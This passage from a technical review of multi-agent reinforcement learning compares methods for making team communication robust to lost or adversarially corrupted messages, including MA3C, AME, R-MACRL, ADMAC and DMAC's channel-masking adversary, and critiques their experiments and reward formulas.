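Over a long training run, the network trains on many samples with both channels missing, but at 4% of the total they have little effect on the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 10 when it has some information and 2 when it doesn't. If a single channel carries the information, 20% dropout lowers the average reward by $0.2\times 8=1.6$, which is a good reason to learn to use a second source. With two sources, the agent loses the information only when both are missing, so a third source adds only $0.04\times 8=0.32$. If using it lowers the reward by more than that, the team does better without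 it. Against an adversary that always cuts the first two channels, the third source would add the full 8.

Random failures also rarely silence the same channels for long. If each channel fails independently 20% of the time at every step, the chance that two given channels are both silent for five steps in a row is $0.04^5$, or about one in ten million. An adversary can silence them for five steps as easily as for one. IBAL, a later method that cuts interactions chosen by mutual information, compares random with targeted masking directly.

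Random message loss therefore discourages dependence on a single sender, but only weakly discourages dependence on a pair or small group. Message-Dropout also can't change which agents send messages to which, because every agent broadcasts in these experiments. It could spread communication only by changing how receivers weigh their messages, which Kim and colleagues didn't measure.

### Losses that follow a pattern

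Message losses on real links are rarely independent. Two robots at opposite ends of a cave lose contact for as long as they stay there, and each may lose contact with all the other robots at the same time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, from December 2025, replaces independent random losses with a model of the link. The model outputs $\iota^{ji}=1$ if a message from $j$ reaches $i$ intact and 0 otherwise. This output can depend on the state of the two agents, such as how far apart they are, and Message-Dropout is the special case where it doesn't.

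Training also uses the model to change the reward:

$$\tilde r=r+\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\Big[\alpha\,\iota^{ji}\,I_{\text{low}}(m^{ji};a^i)-\beta\,(1-\iota^{ji})\,I_{\text{up}}(m^{ji};a^i)\Big]$$

The mutual information $I(m^{ji};a^i)$ measures how much information $j$'s message gives about $i$'s action. It can't be computed exactly here, so two networks estimate a lower and an upper bound. The team gets a bonus, scaled by $\alpha$, when actions depend on intact messages and a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, when they depend on altered ones.

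The experiments use four small tasks from the same family as Cooperative Navigation. In Simple Tag, a chasing task, a team trained with perfect links scored 75.9 when tested with perfect links and 1.5 under the heaviest distance-based loss. Between the same two conditions, the score of a team trained with plain 20% dropout went from 70.3 to 68.7, and that of a team trained with the full method went from 134.7 to 138.0. The standard deviations are very large, about 65 for the dropout team and 90 for the full method, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

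Plain dropout had already removed nearly all the damage from lost messages, including distance-based losses it never trained on. The new method leads by 64 points even with perfect links, so most of its advantage doesn't come from robustness. The ablation supports this, since the score with perfect links rose from 70.3 to 81.3 with the bonus alone, 120.5 with the penalty alone and 134.7 with both. In another task, Simple Adversary, the full method fell from −5.8 to −8.8 under the heaviest loss, slightly below plain dropout at rates of 0.5 (−7.7) and 0.8 (−6.8). Dropout at 0.2 scored only −27.3 there, so the best rate depends on the task.

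Lost messages shouldn't affect agents that use none, yet in Simple Tag the team without communication scored 5.2 with perfect links and 71.2 under the heaviest loss. The test may have fed messages to agents that had never learned to read them, so that the team recovered as the messages disappeared. If so, 71.2 is its real score, and communication added almost nothing, since the team trained with perfect links scored 75.9. The low figures in the no-communication column are therefore poor evidence that these tasks need messages.

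The most useful result for adversarial training comes from comparing link models. By default, the method trains with 20% random message loss. When training instead matched the distance-based message loss used in the test, the score in Simple Spread rose from −127.6 to −98.0 at the medium level and from −128.0 to −107.0 at the heavy level. Teams seem to cope best with the kind of loss they trained with, which is a reason to train with targeted cuts if one expects to face them.

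### Predicting the missing message

An agent that has lost a message can also guess what it contained. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (Kafadar, Özaltun et al., 2026) builds on MARO, an earlier system in which every agent has a recurrent network that takes the joint observation $o_t$ and estimates the change $\Delta o_t` by the next step. If a teammate's observation then fails to arrive, the agent acts on the estimate instead.

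Ordinary training makes the predictor equally good at everything, including the random actions that agents try while exploring and the bad habits they later drop. Kafadar and colleagues weight each training example by its advantage $\hat A_t$, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[w_t\,(-\log p_\phi(\Delta o_t\mid o_t))\big],\qquad w_t\propto\max(0,\,1+\lambda\hat A_t)$$

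The experiments use $\lambda=1$, so an action with an advantage of 1 counts twice as much as an average one, and an action with an advantage of −1 or lower doesn't count at all. The derivation starts from how the predictor's loss would change after the next policy update, but it replaces a term that varies from example to example with the constant $\lambda$, a step Kafadar and colleagues call a heuristic.

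The experiments covered five tasks with two to four agents. The agents trained with perfect communication and were then tested at reception rates from 100% down to zero. The scores below are returns, so less negative is better.

| Task | Full reception | No reception, ordinary predictor | No reception, value-aware predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −24 | −102.6 | −37.5 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −834.4 | −1264.4 | −1133.6 |
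| Spread, 2 agents | −153.8 | −213.8 | −188.9 |
| Spread Blindfold | −423.4 | −422.0 | −424.6 |
| Speaker–Listener | −27.2 | −27.0 | −27.4 |

In HearSee, one agent sees the target but not its own position, and the other sees both agents' positions but not the target. Weighting removed 83% of the loss there, and 30% and 42% in the two Spread tasks, where each agent sees only one coordinate. It made no difference in the last two tasks because the ordinary predictor had lost nothing. Some of the gain may come from batch size, since the value-aware predictor learned from batches of 10 examples and the ordinary one from batches of 32.

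In Speaker–Listener, the listener can't see its target and depends on a speaker who can, yet losing every message didn't lower the score. This is puzzling because no predictor can infer the target's location from messages that never arrived. Perhaps the agents start each episode with shared knowledge of the world, or perhaps the score depends little on the message.

Prediction and a second route differ mainly in how they handle unexpected events. A predictor can extrapolate a teammate's position for a few steps because movement is regular, but it can't anticipate a car that has just entered the road, and a channel is often critical because it carries such news. With a second route, the receiver still gets the news, provided another teammate saw it or passed it on. Kafadar and colleagues tested only independent random loss and left correlated loss and larger teams to future work, so the evidence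 doesn't yet cover an adversary that silences the most informative sender.

### MA3C: attackers that work as a team

The methods described so far fix the disturbance in advance. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, train the disturbance as well as the agents. Their method, MA3C, alters messages but does not drop them. The attacker adds a perturbation $\xi_{ij}$ to each message, so the receiver gets $\hat m_{ij}=m_{ij}+\xi_{ij}$. A fixed limit on the size of the perturbation keeps a defence possible.

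Yuan and colleagues want an attacker that covers every channel, because it might otherwise alter useless messages and miss the vital ones. They also want it to treat each receiver differently, because receivers use their messages differently. In a team of $N$ agents, there are $N(N-1)$ messages to alter at each step, counting both directions. One of their StarCraft maps has 11 agents and therefore 110 messages, each a list of numbers, which is a lot for one learner to choose at once.

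MA3C therefore splits the attacker into $N$ virtual agents. Virtual agent $i$ receives the same observations as agent $i$ and alters only the $N-1$ messages that agent $i$ sends, ten in the StarCraft example. All the virtual agents share one reward, the negative of the target team's, and a central critic evaluates their combined attack during training, which makes the attack a cooperative MARL problem. With 500,000 training samples, the virtual agents hurt the target team more than a single learner controlling all the messages did, and both did far more damage than random noise.

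On a StarCraft map where one scout finds the enemy for two fighters, some attackers learned to alter the scout's messages to send the fighters to the wrong place. Others made the fighters stand idle during the battle, or made one wander off and leave its partner to fight alone.

### Overfitting to one adversary

A team that trains against a single attacker may learn to beat only that attacker. Suppose the attacker always shifts the enemy's reported position three squares east. The team learns to subtract three squares and scores very well under that attack. But an attacker that shifts reports north now defeats it, and with no attacker the team goes three squares too far west.

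MA3C's remedy is a population of 20 attackers. At the start of each episode the target team meets one of them, drawn at random, and so learns to do well on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\hat\pi\in P}J(\pi\mid\hat\pi)$$

Here $J(\pi\mid\hat\pi)$ is the expected reward of team $\pi$ against attacker $\hat\pi$ from the population $P$. Twenty copies of one attacker would be no better than a single one, so Yuan and colleagues measure how much attackers differ by comparing how their victims behave. A network encodes ten episodes played under each attacker as a vector, and two attackers count as different if their vectors lie far enough apart.

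Training alternates between the two sides. The target team first learns against the current population, for about 205,000 samples in most experiments. The team then stays fixed while the population goes through ten rounds of change:

1. The method picks a quarter of the attackers at random and trains each one further against the current team.
2. It compares each new attacker with its nearest neighbour in the population.
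3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the new attacker joins and the oldest one leaves. Otherwise only the stronger of the two neighbours stays.

Most experiments repeat the whole cycle 15 times. If the stated 10,000 samples per round apply to each attacker, the attackers use 500,000 samples per cycle, more than twice as many as the team they are meant to train. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires extra training.

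In most of the tests, every agent broadcasts its observation. In Hallway, agents in separate corridors must reach the goal at the same time. In Gold Panner, three agents start in different regions, only one sees the gold, and all three must gather to load it. The success rates below are averages against 20 attackers that no team had faced in training.

| Training | Hallway, 2 corridors | Hallway, 3 corridors | StarCraft, 3 agents | StarCraft, 11 agents | Gold Panner, 4 regions | Gold Panner, 9 regions |
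|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Random noise | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| One attacker and its past versions | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Population, no diversity rule | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MA3C | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Training with random noise prepared agents poorly for a learned attack. In the three-corridor version of Hallway, the team trained on noise succeeded every time against noise but only 13% of the time against the learned attackers.

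The clearest sign of overfitting also came from Hallway. With three corridors, the team trained against one attacker succeeded 88% of the time under attack but only 67% of the time without an attack, when the team with ordinary training always succeeded. The team trained against a population without the diversity rule scored 96% under attack and 66% without one. Both teams' results without an attack varied so widely, with standard deviations near 0.47, that some training runs must have failed almost completely while others succeeded. MA3C's team scored 98% under attack and 97% without one.

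The case for the population is weaker in the other environments. In Gold Panner, one attacker and its past versions did exactly as well as MA3C, and a population without the diversity rule did worse than either. The table supports the value of a population only for Hallway and the smaller StarCraft map, though Yuan and colleagues conclude that the results demonstrate it. In the larger map, even the team with no special training kept 57%, so either messages hardly matter to the outcome or the attacks hardly affect it.

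The ablations suggest that the attackers' diversity matters more than their number. In Gold Panner with four regions, training against five attackers worked about as well as training against 20, but attackers that were never trained helped little. Under attack, the team lost 7% of its undisturbed success rate with MA3C, 19% with a simpler network for comparing attackers, and 21% with no diversity rule.

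One should discount these results somewhat because the test attackers were of the same kind that MA3C's team had trained against. Yuan and colleagues trained a new population of attackers with MA3C's own procedure and took four from each of five stages of training. Against random noise, a different kind of attack, MA3C's team scored only 79% in the three-corridor Hallway, compared with 100% for the team trained on noise.

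Training against a population of attackers still has a version of the averaging problem. With 20 equally likely attackers, a team that wins 90% of the time against 19 of them and always loses to the last still averages 85.5%. Each attacker has a weight of 5%, close to the 4% weight that 20% dropout gives to losing both channels in a critical pair. The attackers keep changing, so the population may fill up with variants of an attack that works, but the diversity rule works against this by keeping out similar attackers.

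In the broadcasting system every channel is always in use, so MA3C changes how receivers interpret messages, not which channels agents use. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether their trained teams rely more evenly on different senders. A team that has learned to spot implausible messages from its scout could resist corruption very well and still fail when the scout stops sending. DMAC's adversary is meant to provoke this failure by learning which channels to cut.

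## AME and R-MACRL: defending by filtering messages

MA3C teaches a team to cope with attacks by exposing it to them. With AME and R-MACRL, a receiver checks its messages before acting on them. AME takes a vote over small groups of messages, while R-MACRL looks for altered messages and tries to restore them. Ma and colleagues compare DMAC with both defences. Message corruption doesn't need an outside attacker. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a single agent with its own goals learned to send highly manipulative messages.

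### AME: voting over small groups of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) introduced AME (Ablated Message Ensemble) in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. (This is Yanchao Sun, not the Sun of the T2MAC paper.) In a team of $N$ agents that all broadcast, each agent receives $N-1$ messages per step. AME assumes that an attacker can arbitrarily change up to $C$ of them, where $C<(N-1)/2$, so more than half the messages are genuine, but the agent doesn't know which ones.

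There is no attack during training. At each step the agent acts on its own history and $k$ messages drawn at random. This resembles Message-Dropout, except that the number of messages is fixed and the agent also acts on the reduced set while it gathers experience. With eight messages and $k=2$, this drops 75% of them.

After training, the agent runs this policy $\hat\pi$ once for every possible group $G$ of $k$ messages. If its actions are discrete, such as gas and brake, it takes the one with the most votes:

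$$\tilde\pi(\tau,m)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{G\subseteq m,\;|G|=k}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat\pi(\tau,G)=a\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the agent's history and $m$ is the full set of messages. If the agent's actions are continuous, such as accelerations, it takes the median of the recommended values for each component.

One corrupted message spoils every group that contains it, so larger groups are riskier. With eight messages, two of them corrupted, the numbers are:

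| Messages per group, $k$ | Groups | Clean groups | Share clean | Votes an action needs for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 54% | 14 |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 36% | 37 |

For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half the groups to be clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The largest group size that meets this condition in the example is two. For discrete actions, a clean majority isn't enough, because the clean groups may split their votes. The winning action must have more votes than there are corrupted groups:

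$$u_{\max}>\binom{N-1}{k}-\binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

With $k=2$, 13 groups are corrupted, which is why the table lists 14 votes. If all 13 vote for the same harmful action, 14 of the 15 clean groups have to agree on a different action to outvote them. With $k=1$, three of the six clean groups are enough. Smaller groups therefore make the vote safer, but each recommendation rests on less information.

The limit of "fewer than half" is also harder to reach than it looks. Three corrupted messages out of eight are within the limit, but only 36% of message pairs are then clean, so the agent has to consider its messages one at a time. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) argues more generally that assuming a limited number of disturbed channels restricts a defence in complex settings.

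### What the certificate promises

When the condition for discrete actions holds, AME always chooses an action that its policy would also choose for some group of genuine messages, though that action may not be the best one. If the condition holds at every step, the total reward under attack is at least the lowest total the policy could get without an attack, whichever messages it drew at each step. That minimum can still include a crash if a draw can leave out the one warning that would prevent it.

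For continuous actions, each component of the chosen action lies between values that clean groups recommend. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving speed: if some groups recommend 40 mph and others 50, then 45 should be safe. Steering is less forgiving. If some groups recommend passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median may point straight at it. They acknowledge that an action in between can be unsafe, and they bound the resulting loss:

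$$\min_{\nu}\tilde V_{\nu}(s)\;\ge\;V(s)-\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

$V(s)$ is the policy's value without an attack, $\tilde V_\nu(s)$ is AME's value under attack $\nu$, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value any policy can have. $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ measure how much the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state can differ between two actions in the permitted range.

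This bound is weaker than it appears, because $\epsilon_P$ does not measure how close two outcomes are. In a deterministic world where slightly different accelerations lead to slightly different positions, the two next states never coincide, and $\epsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 2. For any $\gamma$ of at least 0.5, the right-hand side is then no higher than the worst value possible, so the bound does not limit the loss. The guarantee about individual actions still holds.

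### AME's experiments

Sun and colleagues tested AME mainly on two tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents look for food of their own colour and tell each other when they see another agent's food. In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products and report the demand they have observed. The attacker targets one agent, and the score is that agent's own reward, averaged over five training runs. They compared AME, using pairs of messages, with an agent that had no defence and one that had trained against two learned attackers.

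With one or two corrupted messages, AME scored about as well as without an attack. With three, it still beat both competitors, although its guarantee doesn't cover that many when it uses pairs of messages. Under learned attacks, the competitors sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. The ranking is clear from the plots, which don't give exact figures.

Adversarial training did no better than having no defence, which matters for DMAC because it relies on adversarial training. Sun and colleagues suspect that an agent can't adapt when any message it receives may contain large changes. In the FoodCollector experiment, they probably made this harder by shuffling the messages before the agent read them, so it couldn't learn to distrust a particular place in the list. But adversarial training did help in the MA3C experiments, where the changes had a size limit. Masking may also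 be easier to adapt to than an arbitrary false message, because a row of zeros shows the agent that something is missing.

Both tasks are well suited to voting. In InventoryManager, all 300 buyers follow the same pattern of demand, so every message estimates the same thing. In a third task, which used learned messages, nine agents each saw small patches of a handwritten digit and had to identify it together. AME stayed accurate there too, and when the corruption was random it tolerated six bad messages out of eight, although its guarantee covered only two.

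AME needs no extra training, but it runs the policy once per group of messages at every decision. Nine agents with groups of two require 28 runs, and 30 agents with groups of five would require 118,755, so Sun and colleagues also offer a version that samples a few groups. Its guarantee holds only with some probability, which rises slowly as more groups are sampled. In the eight-message example, a single group is clean 54% of the time, and a sample of five groups has a clean majority 57% of the time. Yet reading even one random pair worked much better under attack than reading all eight messages, so part of AME's protection seems to come from reading fewer messages rather than from the vote.

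### R-MACRL: finding and rebuilding altered messages

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), the attacker controls one randomly chosen agent, which still acts normally but adds a learned disturbance to its messages. Training rewards the attacker for lowering the team's reward and penalises it for moving a message far from the original, which would make the attack easier to detect.

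Their filter sits between senders and receivers and works in two stages. An anomaly detector $h_d$ gives each message a probability of being malicious and draws a yes or no from it. A reconstructor $g_r$ then takes each suspect message by itself and outputs a corrected version, which goes to the receivers with the untouched messages. In simplified form, training maximises

$$J=J_{\text{reward}}+\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat y\log h_d(m)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat m-g_r(m)\rVert^2\big]$$

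$J_{\text{reward}}$ rewards the detector when the team does well under attack. The second term uses the true labels $\hat y$, which mark whether each message is malicious, and the third compares the reconstruction with the original message $\hat m$. A simulator can supply both $\hat y$ and $\hat m$. The reconstructor also trains on genuine messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

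Xue and colleagues attacked three existing systems and then added the filter. In Traffic Junction, they used TarMAC, in which agents learn how much attention to pay to each message. The success rates, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| | Easy, up to 5 cars | Hard, up to 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 94.9% ± 0.2 |
| Attack | 87.2% ± 4.7 | 88.8% ± 7.3 |
| Attack, with filter | 96.4% ± 1.4 | 93.2% ± 8.1 |

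The filter recovered nearly three quarters of the loss in both versions, but in the hard version the intervals are too wide to show that the attack or the filter had any effect. The attack did more damage in Predator Prey, where CommNet's three predators lost 40% of their return, or 33% when failed catches were penalised. Their return had barely fallen at the start of the attacker's training, when the disturbance was little more than noise. The filter brought their return back towards its original level.

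The team had trouble recovering when either stage was disabled, whether by replacing the reconstructions with random messages or by choosing the message to repair at random.

### When the attacker adapts to the filter

Xue and colleagues then froze the trained filter and let the attacker learn again. The predators' return fell by around 30% without the penalty and 20% with it. The filter had overfit to the attacker it was trained against, which MA3C tries to prevent by using a varied population of attackers.

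R-MACRL treats the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the defender's gain is the attacker's loss. It keeps a set of attackers and a set of filters, and repeats four steps:

1. It plays every attacker against every filter and records the average return.
2. It computes an equilibrium, meaning a probability for each attacker and each filter such that neither side could do better by changing its own probabilities.
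3. It trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
4. It adds both to their sets.

To see why a mixture helps, suppose filter A earns the team 10 against one attack and 4 against another, while filter B earns 6 and 8. An attacker that knows the team's filter can limit the team to 4 if it uses A and 6 if it uses B. If the team uses A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, it averages 7 against either attack. R-MACRL also uses the equilibrium to weight the attackers in training. Those that do the most damage to the current filters get more weight, whereas MA3C weights all its attackers equally.

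R-MACRL had a higher expected return than a single filter in all eight comparisons, by between 2% and 11%. The largest gain was in Predator Prey with the penalty, from 31.9 to 35.4, and the smallest was on a StarCraft map with two attackers, from 15.5 to 15.9.

The StarCraft experiments also show that a learned detector can work when half or more of the messages an agent receives are malicious, which a vote can't. In a team of three, each agent receives two messages, so one attacker controls half of them. In the team of four with two attackers, a loyal agent receives three messages, two of them malicious. AME's guarantee covers neither case. The filter restored cooperation in both, though it took much longer to train against two attackers. It worked because it had learned what these attackers' messages looked like, but an adapting attacker exploits that same knowledge.

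### ADMAC: weighing each message

ADMAC, from *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), weights messages by their estimated reliability instead of taking a vote or repairing them. The agent scores every action from its own observations and memory, then adds a set of scores for each message, multiplied by that message's reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1. A small network estimates the reliability from what the agent itself knows. For example, a message that reports a target where the agent has already searched should get a low weight. The network learns from a mixture of genuine, random and deliberately misleading messages, and a message counts as reliable if it favours the action the agent would have chosen without interference. In three tasks with five agents, ADMAC had the best overall results among four systems, including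 AME and adversarial training. Its estimates were least accurate in Treasure Hunt, where each agent alone knows where its own treasure is. There, 76% of the messages it accepted were reliable, compared with 86% in Food Collector. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that messages with unique information are hard to judge.

### Why a filter needs a second source

Unique information is an even bigger problem for AME. Suppose a car hears from eight others, and only one of them can see a vehicle approaching from behind a building. The car's policy brakes if a group of messages contains a warning and drives on otherwise. Of the 28 possible pairs of messages, seven contain the warning and 21 don't, so the majority vote is to drive on, although nobody has attacked the car. The certificate covers this decision, because driving on gets far more than the 14 votes it needs and is an action the policy chooses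 from genuine messages.

With three cars sending the warning, 18 pairs contain it and the car brakes. If an attacker can turn two of the warnings into false all-clears, the car needs five senders, so that three genuine warnings remain and 18 pairs still contain one. With four senders, only two genuine warnings remain, 13 pairs contain one, and the car drives on. A car that reads all eight messages together and brakes at any warning needs only three senders to still brake after losing any two channels, but one false warning will stop it. The redundancy a team needs therefore depends on whether it expects lost messages or false ones.

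Yu and colleagues' experiments agree with this calculation. AME performed badly in their tasks even without an attack, and they blame the consensus rule, which keeps agents from using exclusive information. Their attacks also sometimes violated AME's assumptions. Each agent received four messages, and at the highest setting the attacker altered each one with 30% probability. If these alterations were independent, at least half of an agent's messages were altered in about 35% of steps.

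R-MACRL's reconstructor has a different source of information, the altered message itself. If the attacker has added only a small disturbance, much of the original can still be recovered. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker may replace the message completely, and that a useful message contains something its receiver doesn't know. The objection is sound for complete replacement, but Xue and colleagues' experiments don't test that case because their attacker is penalized for large changes. Masking is the extreme case, since the reconstructor receives the same row of zeros every time and must therefore produce the same output, which at best is an average message.

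| | Built for | Can draw on | When a message arrives as zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| AME | Any change to fewer than half of an agent's messages | Agreement among the other messages | Counts as one of the corrupted messages, so the guarantee still applies |
| R-MACRL | Learned disturbances from agents under an attacker's control | What remains of the original, and patterns learned from known attackers | Can't tell what the message contained |
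| ADMAC | Changes of any size to some of the messages | The agent's own observations and memory | Can lower the message's weight but not replace its content |

DMAC is designed for targeted masking. A masking test puts R-MACRL and ADMAC in conditions they were not designed for, and it tests AME fairly only when other messages contain the masked information.

### Filtering and choosing partners

A filter affects how agents use the messages they receive, but it doesn't change the communication policy. If a team has learned to send its warnings over one channel, a filter at the receiving end can't make the team send them over a second.

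This limit matters most for teams that communicate selectively. AME's experiments assume that every agent hears from all the others, whereas an agent in I2C or T2MAC may hear from only a few. AME can tolerate up to three false messages out of eight, two out of five, and one out of three. It can tolerate none out of two, because two conflicting messages have no majority. Communicating with fewer partners to save bandwidth therefore weakens any defense that relies on a majority vote.

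If retraining led each agent to consult more teammates, a filter would have more messages to compare. An attacker would also have more places to insert a false message, but the filter could limit the harm. The two approaches address different weaknesses, so a team could use both, though this would increase traffic and the computation needed for each decision.

An even spread helps a filter only if the messages arrive together and overlap in content. An agent that hears from a different teammate at each step uses all its channels equally, but it can't compare messages unless it stores earlier ones, as the agents in FoodCollector do. Eight teammates that each report on a different road also produce even traffic, but none can confirm another's warning. One could test retraining combined with AME by adding AME to a team before and after retraining, then falsifying one or two messages per agent.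 If AME helped the retrained team more, the new channels would be providing information that confirms the old.

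## DMAC: an adversary that learns which channels to cut

DMAC starts from a team that has already learned its task, including whom to message. Ma and colleagues train an adversary to find the channels whose loss would hurt the team most and to mask them during an episode. They then retrain the team's communication policy with the adversary active. The adversary can only remove messages, not alter them, so the success of its attack depends on which channels it masks and when.

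The team's action policy stays fixed while the adversary learns, so the team's reactions are part of the adversary's environment. If the team kept learning at the same time, a channel that was critical in one batch of episodes might have a replacement by the next, and the adversary would have to keep relearning which channels to cut.

### One masking agent per channel

DMAC's adversary is a team of masking agents, one for each channel, so nine target agents require 36 of them. At every step, each masking agent decides whether to mask its channel. MA3C also splits its attacker into cooperating parts, but each part handles everything that one sender transmits. DMAC divides the attack more finely, and each of its agents makes a simpler decision.

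The design closely follows EMAI, an earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers, described in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). EMAI gives every target agent a masking agent that can replace its action with a random one. It trains these masking agents for the opposite goal from DMAC's, rewarding them for masking many agents while changing the team's reward as little as possible. The agents they rarely mask must therefore be the important ones.

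EMAI is reasonable evidence that masking agents can learn which parts of a team matter. In seven tasks, randomising the agent that EMAI ranked highest changed the team's reward by 11% to 118% more than randomising the agents picked by three other methods. On 1c3s5z, the StarCraft map in the DMAC experiments, Chen and colleagues added noise to the observations of the top-ranked agent at each step. The team's episode reward fell by 0.68 when EMAI picked the agent, compared with 0.19 to 0.25 when the other methods did. These tests disturb only one agent at a time, so they can't show whether masking agents would find two parts that matter only together.

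Each of DMAC's masking agents bases its choice on features computed from observations and from a graph embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises a graph. The graph's nodes are the target agents, and its links are weighted by the distance between them. Without the embedding, a masking agent would have little information about where its channel sits in the team. For example, two stalkers far from the others look different in the graph from two in the middle of the group, even if both pairs have the same view of the enemy.

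In simplified notation, masking agent $k$ makes the choice with the higher value:

$$z_k=\arg\max_{z\in\{0,1\}}Q_k(x_k,z)$$

Here $x_k$ stands for the features, $z_k=1$ means "mask" and $z_k=0$ means "leave", and $Q_k$ is the masking agent's learned estimate of how good each choice is for the adversary. The mask then acts on $c_k$, whatever the target team wants to send over channel $k$:

$$\tilde c_k=(1-z_k)\,c_k$$

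The receiver gets $\tilde c_k$, which is the original content if $z_k=0$ and zeros if $z_k=1$. As in other forms of Q-learning, the masking agents must also try choices that don't currently look best, or they would never learn what an untested cut does.

### What the adversary earns

The adversary should do as much damage as it can with few cuts, so DMAC combines the team's reward and the number of masks in one reciprocal:

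$$r^{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{\alpha J+\beta M},\qquad J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

$J$ is the target team's expected discounted reward under the masks. As before, $R$ is the shared reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. $M$ is the number of masks, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each part. As long as the sum is positive, the adversary's reward increases as the team's reward falls and decreases with each extra mask.

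An example with both weights set to 1 shows the effect. The team rewards are invented, but 20 is a realistic score for an undisturbed team. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) uses only positive rewards and scales them so that a team can collect about 20 in an episode.

| Channels cut | Team reward | Masks | Sum | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.050 |
| The critical channel | 12 | 1 | 13 | 0.077 |
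| The critical channel and a second one | 11.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 0.074 |
| Only an unimportant channel | 19.5 | 1 | 20.5 | 0.049 |

The adversary does best by cutting only the critical channel, because a second cut lowers the team's reward by just a further 0.5 but adds 1 to the sum. In general, a cut helps the adversary only if it lowers the team's reward by more than $\beta/\alpha$. Which channels count as critical in DMAC therefore depends on the two weights as well as on the team.

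It also depends on how one counts masks. If a channel cut for 60 steps counts as 60 masks, cutting the critical channel for the whole episode brings the sum to 72 and the adversary's reward down to 0.014, well below the 0.050 it gets for doing nothing. Either the adversary would then cut the channel only at the few moments when it matters most, or the weight on masks would have to be much smaller. Weights that suit a StarCraft battle worth 20 points are unlikely to suit a task with shorter episodes and a different reward scale.

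A real team may also have no channel as important as the one in the example. On the map 1c3s5z, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* reports a 97% win rate for QMIX, a method whose agents exchange no messages after training. A team that could have learned to win without messages may still rely on them, but there may be no single channel on this map whose loss would lower its score by 8 points out of 20.

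### Tasks with negative rewards

The reciprocal is a problem when the sum in its denominator can change sign. A sum of 0.5 gives the adversary a reward of 2, while a sum of −0.5, which is worse for the team, gives it −2. The adversary is therefore penalized for pushing the team's result just below zero, even though its job is to lower that result.

Traffic Junction is a task where this could happen. In the version that Ding and colleagues used, each car gets a penalty of 10 for a collision and a penalty of $0.01\tau$ at every step, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since the car arrived. If ten cars each spend 20 steps on the road without a collision, the waiting penalties come to 2.1 per car, and the team's reward, ignoring discounting, is −21.

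| What the adversary does | Team reward | Masks | Sum | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −21 | 0 | −21 | −0.048 |
| Makes one cut that causes a two-car crash | −41 | 1 | −40 | −0.025 |
| Makes 22 cuts that have no effect | −21 | 22 | 1 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are in the right order because the reciprocal works as intended when every sum is negative. But each mask adds a positive number, so enough masks can make the sum positive. In this example, the adversary gets by far its largest reward from 22 harmless cuts, and it would learn nothing about which channels prevent crashes.

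Cooperative Navigation has the same feature. *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019) gives its usual reward as minus the sum of each landmark's distance to the nearest agent, with a further −1 at each step that has a collision. Adding a large enough constant to the team's reward would keep the sum positive in both tasks. If the DMAC experiments did this, they avoided the problem, but the formula doesn't require adding a constant.

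Negating the sum instead of taking its reciprocal would avoid the difficulty. If the adversary's reward were $-(\alpha J+\beta M)$, the four cases in the StarCraft example would give −20, −13, −13.5 and −20.5, which is the same ranking as before. The traffic example would give 21, 40 and −1, so the crash would rank first and the useless cuts last. EMAI already uses a sum of this kind, adding a bonus for each mask to the environment's reward at each step. It isn't clear what advantage the reciprocal has.

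### Thirty-six choices instead of 69 billion

With 36 channels, there are $2^{36}$ possible combinations of masks at every step, or about 69 billion, which is too many to try them all. The adversary needs the best combination whenever it acts. It also needs the best one for each example it learns from, since the value of a step depends on what the adversary can achieve afterwards.

DMAC gets around this with a central critic that combines the 36 separate values into a single value for the whole set of masks:

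$$Q_{\text{tot}}(x,z)=f_\omega\big(Q_1(x_1,z_1),\dots,Q_K(x_K,z_K)\big),\qquad \omega\ge 0$$

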